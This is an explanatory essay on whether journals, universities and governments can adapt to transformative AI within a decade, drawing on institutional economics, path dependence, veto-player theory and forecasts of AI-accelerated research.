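# Can science, universities and political systems adjust to transformative AI within a decade?

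## What it means for an institution to adjust within a decade

Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. That revolution took generations, and much of the factory law and public schooling that went with it came late. Some researchers expect AI to fit a century of technical progress into ten years and doubt that journals, universities and governments could cope without substantial rebuilding. Others expect these institutions to hold back AI's effects because they change slowly, and some see that as a protection. Who is right depends partly on what counts as adjusting and how long institutions have usually taken to do it.

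An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and shared expectations that organises what people do. In *Institutions*, the economic historian Douglass North (1991) gave a standard definition, "humanly devised constraints", which he divided into informal ones (taboos, customs, codes of conduct) and formal ones (constitutions, laws, property rights). Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before a journal publishes them, is a scientific institution that rests largely on custom. A legislature is a political institution with elected members and a fixed procedure for turning a bill into law.

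In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations, which are the players. In this usage, the degree is an institution and the university that awards it is an organisation. Treating the two as the same is usually harmless in everyday speech, but the difference matters for a forecast about the next ten years, because a university can keep its name, its buildings and most of its staff while the rules its members follow change completely.

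A political order is the basic arrangement of who holds power in a society, how they gain it and what limits them. One example is a constitution that divides power among an elected assembly, an executive and the courts. Science has smaller orders of its own. In many countries, the legislature sets the research budget and panels of scientists choose the projects, and this division determines who can refuse requests from whom.

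Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In science, the term would cover systems that ran whole research projects, so that the supply of trained people no longer limited the pace of discovery. In government, it would cover systems that did most of a civil service's casework and drafting. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the term "advanced AI", meaning systems that approach and exceed human capabilities. A system could be advanced in this sense but transform nothing if few people used it or the law kept it out of important work.

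Finally, institutional inertia is the tendency of an institution's rules to persist after the conditions that suited them have changed. Strict page limits made sense when journals had to pay for paper and postage, but some journals kept them long after their readers had moved online. The sociologist who gave this worry its classic form offered a much grimmer example from government.

### Cultural lag

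William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in a 1922 book, which Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag* calls his first systematic formulation of the idea. He claimed that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. When technology changes first, the customs and laws around it can remain suited to the old conditions for years.

Ogburn's most careful case was injury at work in the United States. Under the common law of negligence, whoever was at fault for an injury had to pay for it. This worked tolerably while tools were simple and accidents few. Machine industry made accidents common, and the courts gave employers defences so strong that injured workers often got nothing. Ogburn judged that the need for automatic compensation arose some time between 1850 and 1870 and was met in about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. Nearly all of that delay came before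 the first state acted. By the end of 1915, within five years of the first state law taking effect, every heavily industrialised state but two had one.

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that many intellectuals kept using the idea of cultural lag even though critics found it too subjective. Ogburn's workers' compensation example shows the problem. He could date the end of the lag by when the compensation laws passed. To date its beginning, he had to apply accident rates from the 1910s to the workforce of 1870 and then decide how many accidents were too many. A reader who thinks industry could not have borne the cost of compensation in 1870 would get a shorter lag from the same facts.

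*Social Change*, a 1924 review, praised Ogburn's treatment of lag but objected that he wrote about culture as something separate from human action. The objection still applies to loose talk of institutions "falling behind" AI. Particular people keep a rule in place, some because they benefit from it, and measuring the lag does not identify them.

### Four levels, four speeds

Ogburn measured one lag at a time. The economist Oliver Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, proposed a more general scheme of four levels of social life, each with a typical time scale.

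| Level | What belongs to it | Typical time for change | Examples from science and government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | Norms, customs, traditions, religion | 100 to 1,000 years | Credit goes to whoever discovers first; losers accept an election result |
| Institutional environment | Formal rules: constitutions, laws, property rights | 10 to 100 years | The statute behind a national research funder; the separation of powers |
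| Governance | How people organise their dealings: contracts, firms, bureaus | 1 to 10 years | A journal's editorial policy; the structure of an agency |
| Resource allocation | Prices and quantities | Continuous | Publication fees; this month's hiring |

Each level constrains the one below it. The examples are the least precise part of the table, because Williamson designed the scheme for economies and placing a journal in it takes some judgement.

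Ten years means something different in each row. For governance it is the top of the range, long enough for a university to renegotiate its contracts and reorganise its departments, perhaps more than once, but it is the bottom of the range for formal rules and very little time for norms. Williamson's example of slow change in formal rules is the European Union, which had been in progress for fifty years when he wrote and which he still placed in the early stages of its development.

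But a civil war, foreign occupation, regime collapse, coup or financial crisis occasionally causes a sharp break with established procedure, making broad reform possible for a while. Williamson says such moments are rare and that people often fail to use them well, partly because they understand institutions so poorly.

These ranges are less reliable than they look in a table. They are orders of magnitude, and the discussion of the levels includes no measurements to support them. The article opens with the admission that economists are "still very ignorant about institutions". The range for formal rules also describes major changes in the rules of the game. A parliament can amend an ordinary statute in a few months, and many of the rules that bear on AI are ordinary statutes.

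A more important gap for this subject is that lower levels also influence higher ones, which Williamson says he mostly neglects. AI tends to enter an institution at the bottom. Somebody buys a subscription, a colleague starts using it too, and the people who write the rules hear of it later. The scheme therefore gives a fair idea of how long a deliberate reform will take, but hardly any idea of how fast a cheap tool can change practice while the rules stay the same.

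### Why a new rule can leave behaviour as it was

*Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions*, a 2004 paper by the Berkeley economist Gérard Roland, classifies institutions by how they change. Political institutions such as electoral rules can change in large steps, and almost overnight in revolutionary times, because somebody has the authority to change them. Nobody has that authority over social norms, which mostly shift slowly and continuously. Legal systems fall in between, because a government can replace a law in a day, but the new law has an effect only if people accept it as legitimate and expect others to obey it.

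This is consistent with the table above, even though the table says constitutions take decades or centuries to change, because the two economists are timing different things. Williamson is describing how long a constitution stands, which may be eighty years, while Roland is describing its fall, which may take a week. Roland compares institutional change to an earthquake, in which pressure builds along a fault for a very long time and then the ground moves all at once.

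Norms and culture change slowly, and this limits what a quick change of rules can achieve. North argued in his lecture that a country may change its rules overnight while its norms change only gradually, and that because norms give rules their legitimacy, revolutions change less than their supporters want. Roland draws a similar lesson from attempts to transplant institutions. European rules worked well in the settler colonies, where settlers brought European culture with them, and much less well in India and Africa. He offers this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is rough, since the settler colonies differed from India in many ways besides culture.

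Some norms change faster than others. Roland cites tolerance for cigarettes as one that can change very rapidly "in historical terms". But Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to put measures against smoking in place after people widely understood the harm. If smoking is an example of rapid change, a decade is a short time to change a norm.

### Adaptation

So far "adjustment" has meant any change that brings rules back into line with conditions. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation more narrowly, as reducing the harm that society can expect from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, or spread into ordinary use. They use the term "capability-modifying" for measures that change the capability or its reach, such as a company declining to build a dangerous system or filtering a system's answers. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and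 reduces the harm in other ways. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions (mitigation) from preparing for the warming that happens anyway (adaptation).

Their example of election manipulation shows how many ways a government can respond without changing or restricting the AI itself. Suppose anyone can produce a convincing fake video of a candidate. A government can deter attempts by criminalising them. It can make them less likely to succeed through public awareness campaigns or technical records of where a video came from. If voters have already been misled, it can investigate openly and in extreme cases run the election again, as several countries have done after other kinds of irregularity. The paper covers only harms, but Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation in general also includes seizing benefits, which are a large part of why laboratories and universities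 would adapt.

Adaptation on their account is a cycle of three steps:

1. People identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens.
2. They look for possible responses and assess those.
3. They implement the responses they have chosen and measure the effect, which takes them back to the first step.

They call a society resilient if it can run this cycle well. Some adaptation happens spontaneously, but they think it usually needs planning. For example, British pedestrian deaths rose and later fell. Speed limits and safety campaigns contributed to the fall, as did more careful pedestrians.

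The definition is hard to apply to a fast-moving technology because it holds the capability fixed, while the capability keeps changing as the institution works through the cycle. A funding agency that needed four years to notice a problem, agree on a response, introduce it and find out whether it worked would finish its first cycle with a tested answer to the AI of four years earlier. In a decade it would complete two cycles and half of a third. A constitutional reform might not complete one. Bernardi and colleagues warn that rapid development could raise problems faster than society can implement solutions, and that some of the damage might be hard to undo. They recommend, among other measures, that companies release their most capable systems in stages to give everyone else more time. Staged release restrains diffusion, so even the case for adaptation relies to a small extent on slowing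 the technology that society is adapting to.

### Three grades of adjustment

Reports that an institution "is adapting to AI" can refer to shallow or deep changes. People may use new tools under the old rules, change the rules, or change who makes the decisions.

A scientific journal can go through every level of adjustment. At the shallowest, authors polish their prose with a chatbot and editors use software to find suitable reviewers. Authors still submit papers, reviewers report on them and an editor decides whether to publish. No committee has to meet before this happens, so people can make these changes as soon as they have an account.

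A journal changes its rules when, for instance, it requires authors to disclose their use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers, and found that 70% of the journals had adopted an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. This was quick by the time scales above, since the chatbots that prompted the policies had been in wide use for only about three years. But authors hardly changed their behaviour in response. The use of AI writing tools rose steeply across disciplines, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy. In a full-text sample of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed any use of AI.

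The disclosure count is the stronger evidence of the two, because it bears directly on what most of the policies asked for. A disclosure rule permits the use of AI, so rising use doesn't show that the rule failed. The comparison is also observational, and the journals that adopted a policy may already have had the most AI-written submissions. The disclosure count doesn't give a rate of noncompliance, because the 75,000 papers include some written without AI and some in journals without a policy. But with AI use as common as He and Bu find it, 76 disclosures are far too few for honest compliance to be the norm. As Roland would lead one to expect, publishers could issue the rule by decision but could not make researchers feel obliged to follow it.

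The journal would change who decides if its publisher transferred the choice of papers from editors and reviewers to an AI system, or to readers who score papers after publication. Government can change at the same three depths. Officials can draft letters with a chatbot, a legislature can require them to disclose this, and a new law can transfer decisions on benefit claims from officials to an AI system.

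A deeper adjustment is not necessarily better, and its depth does not determine how quickly an institution can make it. The owner of a journal can replace its editors within a year, but moving a power out of a legislature may require a constitutional amendment.

Control over an institution's decisions can also shift without anyone intending it. Bernardi and colleagues describe organisations that come to rely on AI for important decisions through a series of ordinary cost-benefit judgements, made without ill intent, until the people nominally in charge can no longer check the work. At a journal, this might begin without any change to its masthead or published rules, with reviewers submitting an AI system's verdict on a manuscript as their own and editors finding the reports adequate.

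## Why AI might change the world faster than institutions can follow

The lag that Ogburn measured built up while technology advanced at an ordinary pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this pace could rise tenfold, bringing a century's worth of new technology in less than ten years. They start from the view that the supply of skilled researchers has historically driven and limited the speed of technical progress.

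### From more researchers to a century in a decade

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4% in their calculations. They measure AI research effort by how many remote human researchers it would take to match the useful thinking that all running AI systems contribute to research. They estimate that this effort could grow about 25-fold a year because of two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. For example, a million tokens (chunks of text) from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later a million from a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies of the same model a year later.

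Suppose AI systems reach parity, contributing as much as all human researchers combined. If each contribution is 1, the total is 2. A year later the human part is 1.04 and the AI part is 25, so the total has grown by a factor of (1.04 + 25) / 2, or about 13. In the following year the AI part would reach 625 and the total would grow another 24-fold.

By the same arithmetic, AI would contribute only 4% as much as human researchers a year before parity, and less than 0.2% a year before that. If the trend held, a science ministry tracking AI's share of research would see almost nothing until shortly before the jump.

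Thirteen times the research effort produces less than thirteen times the progress. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work, which economists call "fishing out". Researchers also duplicate one another's work when many work in a field at once, an effect called "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard growth model and conclude that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year.

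A rough calculation gives a number of about that size. In an ordinary century, 4% annual growth raises research effort about fiftyfold, and the discoveries at the end of the century need that much effort because the easier ones have already been made. Making them at ten times the usual rate takes roughly ten times as many researchers again, or about 500 times the number at the start. Duplicated work pushes the figure higher.

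The assumed supply of AI researchers is far larger than this. In the conservative scenario, companies can no longer scale up training, AI does not speed up its own development, and other gains slow down. AI research effort would still grow fivefold a year after parity. Over the decade, that is about a ten-million-fold increase, enough for more than three hundred years of progress at current rates. The first-year jump would be only threefold, but later growth would more than make up for it.

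The margin is so large that the argument can hold even if the growth rates are far off. It is less secure in assuming that research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge is open to disagreement. A million copies of a model that chooses poor research questions may all choose similar ones. They reply that companies could use the same computing power to run smarter models, which would make their estimate too low. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on predicting how good the models will be as well as calculating how many can run.

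### Speeding up technology alone

If AI sped up technological progress, people would not think or learn any faster, and elections would still be held on the same schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. If every process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner and nothing else would change. But speeding up technology alone is equivalent to keeping technology at its current pace and slowing everything else down.

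"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how institutions could fall behind by imagining that the technical changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened on schedule, but people had been awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. It also imagines the century's events squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within twenty-four hours would have led to a much riskier course.

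If technical change became ten times faster, a legislature's two-year term would span twenty years of change at today's rate. This would be like electing an assembly in 2004 and being unable to replace it until 2024, a period in which smartphones and AI chatbots came into wide use. A funding agency that takes four years to adapt would fall behind by the equivalent of forty years at today's rate.

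Small procedural delays would also hold back more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a rule that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. This rule may help explain why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. If progress were ten times faster, a one-month delay would hold back as much of it as a ten-month delay does now.

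The tenfold conversion is best read as an upper limit on how far a legislature would fall behind for a given speed-up in technology, because twenty years of technical change does not require twenty years of legislative work. Much new technology needs no new law, and if firms and professions are slow to adopt it, few voters will have felt its effects by the end of the term. Legislators could also use AI themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but think good decisions would still be limited by the speed of human thought and by institutional schedules.

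### Slow experiments and weak links

Research also involves physical work, and more AI systems cannot shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by multiplying their estimate of the effort needed by ten, from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. They argue that AI systems could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance enough to produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still.

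The tenfold allowance is a guess, and it may be the wrong kind of correction, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which this assumption fails. Tasks in the model are "weak links", meaning that every task is essential and more of one is a poor substitute for less of another (an elasticity of substitution below one).

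Take two tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂ and, for illustration, an elasticity of one half. Total output is then

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

If both tasks produce 1, total output is 0.5. If AI raises the first to 1,000 while the second stays at 1, total output rises to 0.999, and even an infinite amount of the first task could only bring it to 1. If the two tasks are designing drugs and testing them, unlimited design would double the flow of new drugs, and any further increase would require faster testing.

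Research could speed up greatly even if AI doesn't automate every task. If research consisted of ten equal tasks and AI automated nine of them without limit, output would rise tenfold and then stop rising. That would be enough for a century of progress in a decade if discoveries stayed equally hard to make. But discoveries get harder as the easier ones are made, and the amount of work done on the tenth task could not grow to compensate. The speed-up would then fade unless somebody automated that task too.

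Jones and Tonetti find that US productivity has grown mainly because firms kept moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private business would have had 87% less productivity growth up to 2023. In their simulation where AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite, but not until around 2060.

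The paper is marked as preliminary and warns that its numbers may change. It used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to establish which tasks firms had automated and when, a step it calls "heroic". It also forecasts income, while MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast discoveries, and laboratories could discover a great deal without raising national income much. Even so, the gap between the forecasts is very large. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes such gaps largely to economists' view that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth.

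The two camps disagree less about what happens once automation is complete. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments, argues that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so anyone who believes full automation is possible will struggle to describe a future without explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes when the last weak links disappear. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode even while bottlenecks remain, if tasks are automated quickly enough. The camps differ mostly about how soon the hardest tasks will be automated, and a growth model can't settle that because the modeller has to supply the speed of automation or the assumptions that produce it.

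Weak links should give institutions only limited comfort. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can severely harm the whole chain. A criminal could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system long before any AI could run a clinical trial. Governments might then face some dangers of rapid change without the economic growth that could help pay for a response.

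### How quickly AI is approaching research work

Parity between AI and human researchers is an assumption about AI that does not exist yet. Models went from little better than guessing to outscoring experts on a set of PhD-level science questions within about 18 months, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this does not show the models are close to replacing researchers. Scientists work on projects that last for weeks and go wrong along the way, so the length of the tasks AI can complete is a more useful measure.

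METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses more than a hundred software tasks to estimate AI agents' 50% time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that it is expected to complete on half of its attempts. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. From this trend they made what they described as a naive extrapolation that AI could automate many month-long cognitive tasks within three to six years.

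The trend then steepened. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure would mean roughly a seventeenfold increase a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, gives a rate of about tenfold a year and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures Project used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

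The individual measurements are much less exact than the doubling times suggest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon shrinks to about 70 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that limit in the spring of 2026.

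For an institution, the 80% figure is usually more relevant. A benefits office can't let an agent decide cases unsupervised if half the decisions are wrong, and even one error in five would be far too many. The tasks also all involve software, so a longer horizon is only indirect evidence about laboratory research and even weaker evidence about casework. METR's results support the claim that AI is improving quickly at the kind of work AI developers do, which matters for the forecast because AI research is largely software work.

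### Whether AI research speeds itself up

A technology can help the people who design it without causing runaway progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which saved Xerox's researchers some time as they worked on the next copier, but the benefit faded almost immediately. For AI, they see a roughly even chance that automated research would drive accelerating progress in software. Their conservative scenario doesn't depend on this feedback loop, but their more dramatic one does.

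Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what it would take for progress to accelerate without any additional staff or computing power. Three quantities multiply together:

- the return to research, or how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

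If the product is greater than 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and if it is less than 1, the process dies out. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1 and the response of capabilities to better algorithms at about 6.5. They measure capabilities on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. For the product to exceed 1, AI's effect on research effort has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

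They estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic engineers in a company survey reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points equals about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

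Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point. Faster engineers also don't speed up research as a whole by the same amount, because experiments need a lot of computing power. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that the company found no sustained twofold acceleration it could attribute to AI.

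But these figures are averages over the recent past, and the return seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions in AI research, in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Both companies have a commercial interest in such results, and neither result measures the effect on the pace of discovery. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself but could start to soon.

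For now, this result mainly counts against the more dramatic scenario, in which software improves at an accelerating rate. It is weaker evidence against a century of progress in a decade. The 15% threshold applies when computing power stays fixed, but in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, the computing power for running models doubles every year, so AI could fall short of the threshold and still add a vast amount of research effort.

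Acceleration might also be confined to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, so software and mathematics might advance quickly while fields with answers that are harder to check barely change. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth in spurts, because AI may improve one part of a system until another part, which it can't improve, limits the whole. A mathematics journal would then need to adjust much faster than a drug regulator.

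Cunningham and colleagues warn that regulatory capacity, democratic procedures and legal frameworks might lag behind rapidly accelerating capabilities. They add that rapid change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. Ogburn's account of lag leaves out this possibility. The model doesn't produce this result, and they don't estimate how likely it is. But if it happened, an institution could change very quickly and become less able to protect the public.

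### When the fast decade might begin

The forecasts mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than parity in research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted the report, and people checked and revised it. It found that prediction markets and models of computing trends put AGI in the 2030s, while some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect it within one to four years.

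Surveys of experts give later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives newer estimates from experts and from superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The report uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

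Different definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts, but Sarma and colleagues report that people who share a definition, similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. Forecasts made with several methods have also moved earlier. In the survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a shift large enough to make such forecasts a poor basis for a fixed timetable.

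Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument that a feedback loop, with AI doing nearly all research, would make technical progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41–60%. Yet the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming humans at every task, and 80% within thirty years. Many researchers evidently take the argument seriously but expect the effects to take longer than MacAskill and Moorhouse do.

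These dates determine how long institutions have to prepare before the fast decade begins. If it began in 2047, a legislature with two-year terms would have about ten terms to prepare, enough by Williamson's estimates to reorganise agencies and change some formal rules. If it began four years from now, the legislature would have two terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some work has to start early in either case, because treaties can take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn the subject, and even very capable AI might not shorten either process by much.

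## What holds institutions in place, and what lets them change quickly

A legislature could have ten terms to prepare for the fast decade and still begin it with its current rules. People often keep a rule they agree has outlived its purpose, because switching costs more than anyone will pay or because everyone is waiting for someone else to go first. Reformers who mistake one obstacle for another can waste years, for example by funding new computer systems when the obstacle is a university senate that votes against the change.

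### The cost of leaving a path

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, which is narrower than the common meaning that history matters. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds. Nobody can predict the final mix at the start, but it settles as the draws continue. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, another draw shifts the mix by less than one percentage point.

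Economists call this increasing returns, and Pierson draws four sources of it from research on technology. High set-up costs give people a reason to keep using what they have already paid for, and practice makes them better at using it. A system is worth more to each user when others use it, and people back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. All four apply to a national research funder. A better grants system would have to improve on the present one by enough to outweigh the loss of what thousands of applicants and assessors have spent years learning.

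The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this traps people for long in markets. If another path is better in the long run, investors can pay for the move and collect the gain. Pierson accepts some of this for firms, but points out that nobody can patent a new constitution or raise venture capital for it. Dissatisfied citizens can't easily switch to another legislature, and without anything like a price, it is hard to tell which rule is failing. Politicians also bear the burden of a reform now, while their successors enjoy the benefits. In 1981 President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on what he called "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

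Some of Pierson's evidence for this durability concerns organisations. He cites a count of American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that share for single-sex associations. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades. This is weaker evidence about institutions in North's sense, because the count doesn't show whether the associations kept their rules.

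Anything that lowers the cost of switching loosens this kind of hold. AI might do this by converting old records or retraining staff. A government can also order everyone to switch together, as Britain's did with the metric system. Pierson warns against expecting too much from that example, because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once. He is much less confident that governments will force a change when switching is expensive.

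### Who can say no

A veto player is a person or body whose consent a reform needs. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, argues that veto players determine how far a country can move from its present policies, and that labels such as "presidential" or "two-party" are a poor guide to this. He groups the United States with Italy as countries with many veto players, and the United Kingdom with Greece as countries with one. Having many veto players makes large changes difficult. Having only one makes them possible but not certain, because that player may be content with existing policies.

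Large changes are hardest when veto players are numerous, far apart in their views and united internally. The number of veto players is therefore only a rough guide to how hard change will be. Suppose a country spends 10 billion a year on research, and each veto player will accept any figure closer to its own ideal than 10 is. A player that wants 12 will accept anything between 10 and 14, and one that wants 20 will accept anything between 10 and 30, so they can agree on any figure between 10 and 14. Adding a third player that wants 15 would not narrow that range, because it would accept all of those figures too. But if the third player wanted 9, it would reject any increase and the other two would reject any cut, so spending would stay at 10.

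Reformers can remove a veto point, usually with the agreement of whoever holds it, or wait for an election to bring the veto players' positions closer together. Where legislators can't change the law, Tsebelis expects judges and civil servants to become more active, which may shift power to them. He also argues that deadlock can bring down governments in parliamentary systems and regimes in presidential ones. He takes no position on whether quick change is good, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo.

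Institutions resist change because of organised interests as well as formal vetoes. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies accumulate "distributional coalitions", groups that organise to win a larger share of existing wealth. Suppose a licensing rule earns each of 10,000 professionals an extra £5,000 a year and costs each of 50 million customers £1. The professionals have good reason to hire a lobbyist to defend the rule, but hardly any customer has reason to campaign against it over £1.

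Olson also concluded that these coalitions tend to take longer to decide than their individual members would, with crowded agendas and a great deal of bargaining (Marginal Revolution, *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson*, 2021). In Bischoff's summary of the argument, their growing influence makes regulation more complex and a society less able to adjust to new technology.

If long stability is the cause, an upheaval that breaks up the coalitions would be a cure, though a very destructive one. Olson also thought that "encompassing" groups, which include most of a society, behave better because they bear much of the damage they cause.

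The evidence for Olson's theory is mixed. Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, tested it on American states over the twentieth century and found no convincing sign that older states grew more slowly. Younger states also tended to have relatively large governments, when the theory might suggest small ones. Other tests have been more favourable. But economic growth is only an indirect measure of whether institutions can adjust, so even a favourable result would not show how many years of delay a coalition causes. Olson's argument is more useful for working out who will resist a reform than for estimating how long they will resist it.

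### Rules and people that depend on one another

A reform can fail even when nobody opposes it, if the old rule fits the rules around it. This is called institutional complementarity, which means that each arrangement is worth more alongside others that suit it. Suppose a research funder awards grants once a year and universities hire researchers once a year. Each side gets 3 points if both keep their annual calendars, 4 if both switch to monthly ones, and 1 if only one side switches. Both would prefer monthly calendars, but whichever side switches first drops from 3 points to 1.

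They could escape by changing both calendars on the same date, or by making one flexible enough to work with either version of the other. If one side moved alone and held out, the other would gain by following, going from 1 to 4. Complementarity therefore makes change rarer but tends to make it larger. North wrote of an "institutional matrix" of interdependent rules, and Pierson thinks path dependence is often strongest at this level, where no single organisation can redesign the whole.

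People following the same norm can trap one another in much the same way. Hiring committees count publications in certain journals, so a young researcher who finds those journals slow and overpriced submits to them anyway. If she applies to twenty departments and two have stopped counting, publishing elsewhere still hurts her at the other eighteen. Departments have a similar problem, because if one stopped counting, its staff would have weaker CVs for their next applications. The norm can survive even if most people who follow it dislike it.

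Roland's point that nobody has authority over norms is a little too strong here. A large funder could refuse to consider journal titles, or many departments could announce the same change together, and either would alter what researchers expect. The norm might then collapse within a few hiring rounds, even after lasting for decades. Even many private complaints have little effect without such a signal.

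### An illustration with five consents

Needing several separate approvals can delay a reform for years. In an invented example, five bodies must agree to a reform in the same year, perhaps a ministry, two chambers of parliament, a research funder and an association of universities. Each decides independently of the others, and earlier decisions don't affect later ones. If each has a 70% chance of agreeing in a given year, the reform has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of passing that year. The expected wait is 1/0.7⁵, or about six years.

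| Chance that each body agrees in a year | Chance that all five agree | Expected wait | Chance of passing within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 32 years | 27% |
| 70% | 17% | 6 years | 84% |
| 90% | 59% | 1.7 years | Over 99% |
| 95% | 77% | 1.3 years | Over 99% |

Suppose a crisis raises each body's chance of approving the reform from 50% to 95%. The reform becomes about 25 times as likely to pass that year, even though no single body's chance has doubled. If the crisis had raised only one body's chance, the reform's chance would have risen from 3% to just 6%. This is why years of lobbying one body at a time can produce no visible result, while a shock that moves them all together can produce a law within months.

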